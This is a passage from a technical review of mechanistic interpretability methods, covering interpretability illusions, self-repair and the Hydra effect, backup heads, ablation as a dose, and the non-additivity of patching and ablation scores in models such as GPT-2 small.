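Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a direction can be genuine even if it relies on a part that later weights ignore. A network's activations vary in many directions, and they see no reason why later weights should respond to all of them. They apply the test to the third unit of the copying network, which carries the signal. When they remove the ignored part of the direction (0, 0, 1), a patch from 5 into 1 raises the output only to 1.8, or 20% of the full change, so the test would classify even the correct direction as an illusion.

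The result depends on whether the patch rescales the vector after removing the ignored part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues patch with this shorter vector. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch along the line through it, which means rescaling it to length 1. The output then reaches 5, and the correct direction passes. But $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ passes too, because the network has only one output and the connected part of every direction lies on the same line. With the shorter vectors, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. Neither version of the test therefore distinguishes the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction there is artificial, since rotating the hidden units swaps the directions' roles.

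In their reply, Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2 small. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. That is true, but the average logit difference here is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 46.7% fall in the logit difference would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1, which is a real effect for one component, even if it rarely changes the answer.

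Their criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction may only force one particular answer. The experiment with names doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

Wu and colleagues are right that a direction can be genuine even if part of it is ignored. But the experiment with random weights is still strong evidence that a patch can succeed with a spurious direction. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP block might contain two real signals that normally cancel. They consider this unlikely because directions like theirs should exist in almost any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

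Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state doesn't show whether the direction is faithful either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also had a larger effect than its whole state. Checking that the patched state has a normal size isn't enough, because a patch along one direction never moves a state further than replacing the whole state would.

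*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to lower the risk by looking for groups of directions that vary independently of each other, instead of training a direction to change the output. It also patches only in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests ways of detecting bad patches on cases where the true mechanism is known.

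### Matching the method to the question

The table pairs common questions with suitable choices.

| Question | Replacement | Output measure |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if this component is switched off completely? | Zero | Log-probability or task performance |
| Does the model use what this component adds on particular prompts? | Mean or resample, from prompts of the same task | Log-probability or KL divergence |
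| How does the model choose between two answers? | Value from a matched prompt | Logit difference |
| How well could the model do without this component's information? | Optimal constant | KL divergence |
| Why does the model expect a name at all? | Mean over ordinary text | Total probability of all names |
| Does the model use this direction? | Patch along it in the residual stream | Logit difference and accuracy on new prompts |

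For the question about expecting a name, Miller and colleagues suggest setting the component's output to zero. Replacing the output with its average over ordinary text should be more selective, because the average keeps whatever the component outputs for every kind of text.

To make scores comparable, a study has to report all six of Miller and colleagues' choices, the exact point in the code where the replacement happens, and the prompts that supplied the replacement values. It also has to report the formula for the score, including the order of averaging, the unperturbed value, and the spread across prompts. The unperturbed value matters because a fall of 0.5 in logit difference removes most of a starting value of 0.6 but less than a tenth of a starting value of 6.

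The score should also be compared with the score for random components. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, ablated parts of Gemma-2-2B that were more active on stories, then rated its writing from 1 to 5 for how far characters drive the events. Ablating selected sparse autoencoder features lowered the rating by 1.86, while ablating the same number of random features lowered it by 0.36. Ablating selected attention heads lowered it by 0.15, but ablating random heads lowered it by 0.13, so the 0.15 alone would have been misleading.

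Researchers should also select components on one set of prompts and score them on another, because the top components in any ranking are there partly by chance. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* did this for copying in GPT-2 small. Across all 144 heads, the effects on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.974. The five selected heads had a larger average effect on the second set than nearly all of 1,000 random groups, including groups drawn from the same layers.

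## Why can removing an important component barely change the prediction?

Even with a sensible replacement and output measure, ablation can make an important component look almost useless. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports an example from the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small has to choose "Mary" over "John". The logit difference between the two names is 2.57, and the three Name Mover Heads directly contribute 2.52. Setting all three heads' outputs to zero lowered the difference only to 2.29.

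The table splits the logit difference into what each group of components adds directly. The row for everything else is the remainder.

| Source | Full model | Name Mover Heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Mover Heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 Backup Name Mover Heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backup heads offset 1.11 of the loss. The other 133 heads together offset slightly more, 1.16, by going from opposing the correct answer to weakly supporting it. The backup heads seem to have taken over the function that was removed, while some of the others, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads, may simply have had less to oppose.

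### Direct and total effects

The contribution score $C(c)$ is a total effect, so it includes the responses of later components. If $R$ stands for those components and $r(x)$ for their values in the unperturbed run, the direct effect is

$$D(c) = m(x) - m\big(x \mid \text{do}(c=\tilde c,\ R=r(x))\big)$$

Researchers interpret the gap $D(c) - C(c)$ as self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3.

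The gap can also be negative for a head that supports the answer, which means later components made the damage worse. This is normal for components that mainly pass information to later components, such as the S-Inhibition Heads, whose total effect is much larger than their direct effect. The gap is therefore most useful for components that write the answer themselves. It also doesn't distinguish between the different causes of later changes that reduce the damage.

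### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the direct and total effects of ablating each attention and MLP layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. On 1,209 factual prompts, it replaced one layer's output at the last position with that layer's output on other prompts. If an ablation also breaks later components, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most layers.

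In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 add much more to the answer's logit. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Other attention layers barely changed, but late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less after the attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated.

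In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response to ablating that layer came from MLP layers lowering the answer's logit less. The image of heads growing back therefore fits the layer 18 example better than it fits layer 23.

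McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why the two cases look alike under ablation. In this model, a component has the value $x = u$, and the output is $x$ plus a later response.

- In erasure, the response is always $-x$, so the output is 0 with or without the component.
- In self-repair, the response is 0 while $x$ is intact and $u$ when $x$ is missing, so the output is $u$ in both cases.

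With $u = 3$, removing the component leaves the output unchanged in both networks, at 0 in the first and 3 in the second, even though only the second has a backup.

It isn't obvious why a model would learn to withstand damage that never happens in normal use. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but dropout isn't necessary, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it and still compensated. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training updates may sometimes break a component, which would favour networks that can compensate, but they call this a conjecture.

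### Single heads on ordinary text

Self-repair also occurs after smaller changes than ablating a whole layer, and on a wider range of text than factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary text, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The models compensated for the ablation of many heads in later layers, but rarely completely.

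The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes self-repair was larger than the head's original direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms and concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

One is the normalisation before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head that supports the answer usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor changes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, and the replacement has no direct effect of its own, the correct token's logit $z$ changes by

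$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)z \;-\; \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,D$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. The same rescaling would add only 0.06 to a logit difference of 3, so this mechanism matters less for logit differences than for single logits.

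For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing. Across many layers and models, normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, which turns negative values into zeros and can raise the average. They also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, although it is a share of the direct effect. If later components restore 70% of a direct effect in total, 30% of the direct effect is 43% of the repair.

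The other mechanism involves MLP neurons that respond to a head by counteracting its effect. When the head is ablated, these neurons counteract less, a change that Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. They ablated a head just before the last MLP block of Pythia-160M and, for each token, identified the neuron that compensated most for the ablation. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.

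A few neurons can account for a large share of the effect. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last MLP block's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the important neurons differ from text to text. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of neurons change by small amounts that largely cancel, so adding up the most helpful ones can overstate the total.

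Partial repair doesn't necessarily hide an important head from a circuit search, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A head that loses 70% of its apparent effect may still stand out. The search is likely to miss borderline heads and heads with complete repair.

### Removing the main heads first

Backup heads are easy to miss for another reason. While the main heads work, removing a backup has little effect, just as removing an irrelevant head does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore removes a chosen set of primary heads $P$ first and then measures every other head again. Its score for head $u$ is the growth in that head's effect:

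$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_{P}-z_{P\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing}-z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z_M$ is the vector of logits after removing the heads in $M$, and $\varnothing$ means no head is removed. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the original probabilities and averaged over prompts. Suppose a backup head adds 4 to the logit of "Mary" only when the primary heads are removed, and "Mary" has a probability of 0.5. Removing the backup alone changes nothing. Removing it after the primary heads gives a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 4^2 = 4$, so its growth is 4. Removing an irrelevant head has no effect in either case, so its growth is 0.

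On the indirect-object task, the researchers used the three Name Mover Heads as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads. Ranking by growth put a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ablating one head at a time and 76% for measuring effects only after the primary heads were removed. But only four of the eight known backups ranked in the top eight, and six in the top 20.

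The result depended on which heads the researchers removed first. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most like the Name Mover Heads in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed these sets instead, backups ranked above other heads only 40% of the time. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either, because holding its divisors at their original values raised the success rate from 94% to 98%.

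One of the backup heads is 10.6 (layer 10, head 6). Its direct contribution to the logit difference was 0.07 in the intact model and rose to 0.21 after the researchers removed the Name Mover Heads. That increase replaced only 0.14 of the 2.52 that had been lost, so the compensation by backup heads consists of many small changes.

To test whether the backups together sustain the answer, the researchers removed the Name Mover Heads and held the eight backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added directly, so other components probably compensated for this change too. Holding the eight heads with the highest growth lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the result for random heads varied a lot.

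Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. The researchers compared growth scores with how much each head sustained the output, which they measured by preventing the head from responding. The two rankings agreed in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. They also tested the method on induction, the copying of repeated sequences, in eight models from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In all eight, adding the selected heads to a circuit worked better than adding random heads. It beat a simpler alternative, adding each model's next-strongest induction heads, in only five.

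### Every ablation as a dose

All of these studies compare an intact run with a run in which something is missing. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that two runs aren't enough to show that a later component has changed its behaviour, because it may follow the same rule in both but receive a different input.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. They measured the average logit of the correct verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens. In each model, they found that a core of one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of this difference.

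Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's value on one statement and $a(x')$ its value on the partner. Their midpoint is $m$, and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the partner statement. Suppose the neuron's value is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. On the true statement, setting the neuron to 4 is a dose of 0, but setting it to zero is a dose of −4, which takes it far past its value on the false statement. On the false statement, zeroing is a dose of +4, which strengthens the signal for "false". So zeroing doesn't remove this neuron's signal in either case.

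Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average, but not for every pair. If the overall mean is 4 and a pair has values of 5 and 4.6, replacing the 5 with the mean again gives a dose of −4. With resampling, the dose depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. Experimenters using these methods don't choose the dose, which varies from prompt to prompt.

### Counterweights and relays

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit supported the correct verdict. They replaced the unit's value with the one it had on the partner statement, where they had given the core the mirror-image dose, and recorded the fall in the output measure. They found that the unit's contribution roughly followed a straight line:

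$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is what unit $r$ contributes when the core carries no signal. The slope $\gamma_r$ is how much the unit's contribution changes as the core's signal grows. A unit is a relay if it contributes more as the signal grows (positive slope) and a counterweight if it contributes less (negative slope).

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is −0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.6. In the unperturbed run, where the dose is 1, the unit contributes −0.8, so it opposes the verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes −0.2, and at −1 it contributes +0.4. An experimenter who compared only doses of 1 and 0 would record a gain of 0.6 and might call it repair, although the same fixed rule determines the unit's contribution at every dose.

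The researchers tested 81 later units, mostly MLP neurons, whose output weights raise or lower the scores of words related to truth or falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Because the researchers selected the units by vocabulary, this ratio is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. But both new doses lie between the fitted ones, and an appendix shows that joining neighbouring measurements predicted the responses better than a single line did. The results support a smooth, nearly linear response more than an exactly linear one. The response levels off beyond −1.

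The weights provide separate evidence that the response exists before any ablation. Units whose input weights more closely matched the direction in which the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But this match didn't predict whether the slope was positive or negative, and it predicted a unit's effect in the unperturbed run about as well as it predicted the slope's steepness.

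### Which earlier findings does this explain?

Ahmad and colleagues apply their account to the backup heads, the Hydra effect and Rushing and Nanda's results, but they directly tested only the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 small, they used pairs of prompts with the two names swapped and gave two of the Name Mover Heads, 9.6 and 9.9, a range of doses. Of the ten heads from the published circuit that lie in later layers, seven followed the line, all with negative slopes.

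Head 10.7, one of the Negative Name Mover Heads, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13, for a backup head. The other Negative Name Mover Head, 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled 10.7. Two backup heads had slopes indistinguishable from zero, including 10.6, the example in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The two studies' results are compatible because *Conditional Co-Ablation* deleted all three Name Mover Heads, while this study changed the signal in two of them and left the third free to respond.

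The case for standing opposition is strong for head 10.7, which works against the answer in the intact model, but weaker for the backup heads. Their direct contributions add up to +0.57 before any ablation, so as a group they already support the answer. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more when the Name Mover Heads' signal is weaker. Calling the backup heads counterweights is therefore misleading, because it suggests that they mainly oppose the answer.

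Not every ablation can be treated as a dose. A neuron's value is a single number, so any replacement lies on the line through its two original values. But a whole head or layer outputs a vector, and zeroing or resampling it usually produces a vector off the line through the two original outputs. One dose therefore can't describe everything that changed when McGrath and colleagues replaced a whole attention layer.

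The new results also don't rule out repair through normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three units they checked. But they swapped the core's signal instead of deleting it, and a swap doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm. They acknowledge that their check doesn't carry over to deletion, where Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30% could still be right.

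### Telling compensation from standing opposition

The weights are the same with and without the ablation, so in one sense the model already contained every response to it. It is more useful to ask what rule a later component follows and whether that rule also operates on ordinary prompts. The table lists four observations that would help answer this.

| Observation | Standing opposition | Active compensation |
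|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the unperturbed run | Negative | Near zero or positive |
| Contribution when the main signal is neutral | Near zero or still negative | Positive |
| Response to strengthening the main signal | More opposition | Little or no change |
| Response of one prompt to gradual removal | Steady change | Little change, then a jump |

The contribution at a neutral dose is more informative than the contribution at −1. At −1, the core pushes towards the wrong answer, so a unit that always opposes the core will support the right one even if it has no information of its own about the answer.

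Backup heads seem to compensate gradually rather than switch on at a threshold. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* weakened the Name Mover Heads in steps of 25%, the average damage from removing a backup head rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. But if each prompt had its own threshold, the average over many prompts could look just as smooth. Plotting the response for each prompt separately would settle this.

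None of these studies gave the main components a dose above 1, which would be the most direct test of standing opposition. Rushing and Nanda came closest by adding a head's output back into the residual stream that the same head reads. In GPT-2 medium, one head's contribution then fell in proportion to the amount added, as one would expect if the head always responds to how much of its effect is already present in the stream, but other heads contributed more.

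A component can follow a permanent rule and also be a real backup. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that the residual stream holds a partial answer and each layer adds what is still missing. A head that worked this way would support the answer in normal use, but it would do less when earlier heads had done enough and more when an experimenter removed them. They report two findings that support this idea: backup heads copy names in some ordinary text, and these heads start copying when they receive the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read. They also note, as evidence against it, that induction heads don't seem to have backups.

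If holding a later component at its original output after the removal makes the prediction worse, that component's response was helping to preserve the prediction. This test doesn't show whether the component responded by adding support for the prediction or by reducing its opposition to it.

### When the damage is in the prompt

Unlike the loss of an attention head, damaged text is something models encounter in normal use. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models cope with missing, misspelled or replaced words. They used five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained two small Transformers without MLP blocks on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8.

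The two small models were trained only on undamaged sequences. When zeros replaced 10% of the numbers, the larger, ten-layer model still predicted the next number correctly 95% of the time. Its accuracy was 67% with 30% of the numbers replaced and 23% with half replaced. This differs from repair after an ablation because the model can infer the pattern from the intact numbers without any component taking over from another.

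Garg and Beck traced the recovery by patching states from the undamaged run into the damaged one. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, patching a damaged position changed the correct token's logit about 20 times as much as patching an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching intact positions had a larger effect, and in late layers nearly all of the effect came from patching the last position. The pretrained models showed a similar shift.

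In any patching sweep, the effect has to start where the prompts differ and end at the last position, so these results alone aren't enough to identify a repair mechanism. But training can improve the recovery. After further training on sequences with half of the numbers replaced, the ten-layer model's accuracy fell to 50% at 90% damage, compared with 40% damage before.

Garg and Beck also tested whether recovery depends on particular attention heads in the ten-layer model. They made four, six or all eight heads attend equally to every available position, one layer at a time, and averaged the accuracy over the ten layers. The table gives the results for all eight heads.

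| Numbers replaced in the prompt | Accuracy with normal attention | Accuracy with eight heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

They conclude that recovery relies on information accumulated in the residual stream, not on any single specialised head. But one layer could be important even though the average drop is small. If ablating one of the ten layers lowered accuracy by 20 points and ablating any of the others had no effect, the average would fall by only 2 points, as it did with 30% of the numbers replaced. The other nine layers could also have compensated for the ablated one. Separate results for each layer would test the first possibility, and ablating several layers at once would test the second.

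## Can the contributions of separate components be added up?

If contribution scores added up, a researcher could test each component once and predict the effect of removing any group of them. Self-repair is one reason why this often fails. Scores add exactly when the output measure has the form

$$m(x) = b + \sum_i q_i(x)$$

where $q_i(x)$ is what component $i$ supplies on prompt $x$, $b$ is a constant, and removing one component leaves every other term unchanged. Zeroing a group of components then lowers $m$ by the sum of their terms, whatever else is missing.

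Direct effects on the logits meet these conditions if the final normalisation acts as a fixed scaling, but total effects usually don't.

### What breaks the sum

The table gives six invented examples in which a researcher removes two components, separately and then together. Each number is how much the output falls.

| Output and set-up | Remove one | Remove the other | Sum | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
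| Logit difference, independent terms | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Probability, same components | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Attention weight on two similar tokens | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.997 |
| Normalised output | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| MLP neuron with a threshold | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Later component that uses an earlier one | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

In the top two rows, each component adds 2 to the logit difference, for a total of 4. Their effects on probability don't add up in the same way, because the softmax is not linear. If only two answers are possible, removing one component lowers the probability of the correct answer from 98% to 88%, and removing both lowers it to 50%.

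The softmax inside a head can hide shared evidence, as with AtMan's panda patches. If two tokens have attention scores of 5 and a third has a score of 0, the first two together get 99.7% of the weight. Blocking either one leaves the other with 99.3%.

In the normalisation example, two components write vectors of length 3 and 4 at right angles, and the model divides their sum by its length, 5. If the output is how far the normalised sum extends in the shorter vector's direction, it is 3/5, or 0.6. Removing the component that wrote the longer vector reduces the divisor to 3 and raises the output to 1, although that component wrote nothing in the shorter vector's direction.

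The neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 3, and each of two heads supplies 2, so it outputs 1 with both heads and 0 if either is missing. In the last row, the earlier component adds 1 to the output, and the later one adds twice what the earlier one wrote. Both components are linear, but adding their scores counts the later one's 2 twice.

Removing two components together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects if they can replace each other, and less if one depends on the other. Some papers nevertheless call the second pattern redundancy. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does so for a small Transformer that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions. Removing two heads in the same layer lowered the logit difference by 0.732, compared with 2.244 for the sum of their separate effects. At least one head must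 have had a separate effect of 1.122 or more, so removing both did less damage than removing that head alone, which would not happen if the heads were interchangeable. Pairs of heads from different layers had roughly additive effects.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the word in the same sense for AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model. Removing selected attention heads and MLP neurons together had 24% less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The other models showed smaller interactions, which the paper does not interpret without replication.

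### A contrast and a level

Even when scores add exactly, patching and ablation can give opposite impressions of a component. Suppose a network answers "A" when its readout is positive and "B" when it is negative. The readout is −0.2 plus the contributions of two components. Khemais (2026) calls these components carriers in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. Each carrier contributes 2.6 on input A and −0.4 on input B.

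| Change | Readout on A | Readout on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Copy one carrier from the other input | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Zero one carrier | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Zero both carriers | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Set one carrier to its average, 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Set both carriers to their average | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Patching either carrier from A into B changes the answer to "A", but zeroing either carrier doesn't change the answer on either input. A researcher might therefore conclude that each carrier controls the decision after only patching, or that neither matters after only zeroing. The two methods disagree even though this network has no self-repair and its terms add exactly.

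Khemais proves that the two experiments measure different quantities. Patching carrier $i$ from A into B changes the readout by

$$q_i(A) - q_i(B) = 2.6 - (-0.4) = 3.0$$

which is a contrast between two inputs. Zeroing it on B changes the readout by $-q_i(B) = 0.4$, which depends only on the carrier's level on that input. Neither quantity limits the size of the other. If a component instead contributed −1.5 on both inputs, and the total on B were still −1.0, patching it would do nothing, while zeroing it would raise the readout to 0.5 and flip the answer.

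The disagreement comes from the replacement value, not from the difference between changing activations and editing weights. The paper presents it as the latter because its ablations remove directions from weight matrices, but it also proves that, for a single component, removing a direction from the output weights has exactly the same effect as removing it from the component's output during a run. The replacement value does change the result in mean ablation, where setting one carrier to its average over A and B flips the answer on B, although zeroing it did not.

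A similar pattern appears in vision-language models when an image contradicts what the model learned in training. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed groups of heads that promote the remembered answer. In Qwen-VL 7B, the group had 21 heads, and on 85.5% of the examples where removing the whole group changed the prediction, removing just one head never did. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Removing single heads still lowered the remembered answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7. The heads' contributions could therefore add up even when removing any one head leaves the prediction unchanged, as long as no single contribution is larger than the margin.

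### Testing the additive picture

Khemais tested the theory on small Transformers that recall values from a list of key-value pairs. A marker and a token follow the list. The marker indicates whether the token is the key to look up or an encoded version of it, which the network must decode using a fixed substitution.

In one network, patching the first layer's MLP output between the two formats changed the answer 85% of the time, with a median recovery of 1.043. After the same site was ablated, the network still answered 57% of prompts in the affected format correctly. Nearly all the errors came from looking up the disguised key as written, so the ablation had removed the translation but not the ability to look up values.

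This fits the theorem but is a milder case than the two-carrier example, because the ablation still caused errors on 43% of prompts. The comparison may also be uneven, because the paper's standard ablation removes only the few directions that vary most between the formats, while a patch replaces the component's whole output.

A further test compared the readouts of networks with components removed to an additive prediction, which holds the remaining components at their original values. Khemais called the largest gap between predicted and actual readouts the interaction. Across 14 sets of removed components in five networks, the prediction met preset accuracy criteria whenever the interaction was at most 6.78 logits and failed whenever it was at least 9.95. No set fell between these values, which suggested a usable cutoff.

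The separation did not hold when Khemais fixed the rule and applied it to all 39 possible sets in the same networks, including 25 new sets. Nine sets were exceptions to the rule, and seven fell in the range that was supposed to be empty. Three of the original 14 changed sides when measured on new prompts. The interaction still had a rank correlation of −0.83 with how often the additive prediction was right.

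That correlation is strong but partly expected, because both numbers measure how far the same prediction is from the same network's output, one in logits and the other in answers. A network trained on a different recall task gave a correlation of −0.90 over 15 sets. To get that many sets, Khemais had to lower the threshold for counting a component as a carrier.

In one of the original networks, a larger ablation reversed which prompts the network got wrong. With one head removed, the network misread 93% of prompts with plain keys and answered 96% of those with disguised keys correctly. When Khemais also removed the MLP block in the same layer, the network misread 98% of the disguised keys and answered almost all prompts with plain keys correctly. Reversals like this can occur even in an additive network. In the two-carrier example, zeroing both carriers makes every answer "B", while setting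 both to their average makes every answer "A". Both changes remove the whole difference between the inputs, but they leave different constants.

### The interaction inside a patching score

The carriers have the same effect in either patching direction. Copying one from A into B raises the readout by 3.0, and copying one from B into A lowers it by 3.0. In a real Transformer the two effects can differ greatly. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why using four runs. Let $Y$ be the output measure, with the first subscript showing which prompt the rest of the model received and the second showing which prompt supplied the component's value:

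| | Component's clean value | Component's contrasting value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{10}$ |
| Contrasting prompt | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{00}$ |

Noising, which puts the contrasting value into the clean run, measures $Y_{11}-Y_{10}$. Denoising, which puts the clean value into the contrasting run, measures $Y_{01}-Y_{00}$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\underbrace{(Y_{11}-Y_{10})}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{(Y_{01}-Y_{00})}_{\text{denoising}} + \underbrace{(Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

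The interaction is the change in the component's effect when the rest of the model switches from the contrasting prompt to the clean one. For example, suppose the output is $M + R - 0.9MR$, where the component $M$ and the rest of the model $R$ are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. The four outputs are $Y_{11}=1.1$, $Y_{10}=1$, $Y_{01}=1$ and $Y_{00}=0$. The component's effect is 1 under denoising and 0.1 under noising, so the interaction is $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$.

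Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising result the pure indirect effect and the noising result the natural indirect effect, although Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity they call pure. The denoising result also depends on the prompt that the rest of the model receives, so "pure" doesn't mean that it is the component's true contribution.

They also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

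$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_R\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and $\delta_R$ is the difference in everything else in the residual stream at that point. $\Psi$ is the output as a function of the stream, and its matrix of second derivatives, $\nabla^2\Psi$, measures how much $\Psi$ curves. The interaction is small when the prompts are similar or the later computation is nearly linear. Halving both differences cuts the limit on the interaction to a quarter.

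Experiments on GPT-2 small are consistent with this. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the model's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the contrasting prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three new names. With new names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15.

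Interactions are also rare in Transformers that researchers compile from known programs, like the ones Miller and colleagues examined. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions for any component or pair of inputs in 99 of 129 such models. A search method that works on these models may therefore fail on trained ones.

### What GPT-2's circuit hides from each method

The table shows the effects of selected heads from the indirect-object circuit, measured using contrasting prompts with three new names. The effects are in units of logit difference, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

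| Head | Class | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

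Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks twelfth by noising. Head 9.6, one of the model's main name-copying heads, ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising, because removing it from the clean run improves the answer.

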